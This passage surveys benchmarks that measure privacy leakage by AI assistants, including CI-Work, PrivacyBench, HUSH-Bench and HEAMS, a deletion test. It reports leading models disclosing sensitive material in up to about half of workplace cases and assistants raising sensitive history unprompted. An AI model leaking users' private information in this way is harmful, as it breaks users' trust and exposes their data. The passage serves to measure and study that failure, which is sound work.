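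This favours retrieval over sending everything, though the model was weak and completed at most about a fifth of the tasks under any condition. The result also means that a test needs to do more than check each record for sensitive content.

In *CI-Work*, a test of workplace assistants by Fu, Qin and colleagues, leading models disclosed sensitive material in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. *PrivacyBench* (2025) plants secrets in a user's data and tests whether they come out over a multi-turn conversation. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) covers assistants that bring up sensitive history when the user's latest message gives them no reason to.

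*HEAMS* (2026) adds a test of deletion. Each of its 100 scenarios introduces a chain of related facts over several sessions, and a judging model compares the assistant's answers before and after the user asks for a correction or deletion. The chains matter because deleting one fact can leave others that imply it.
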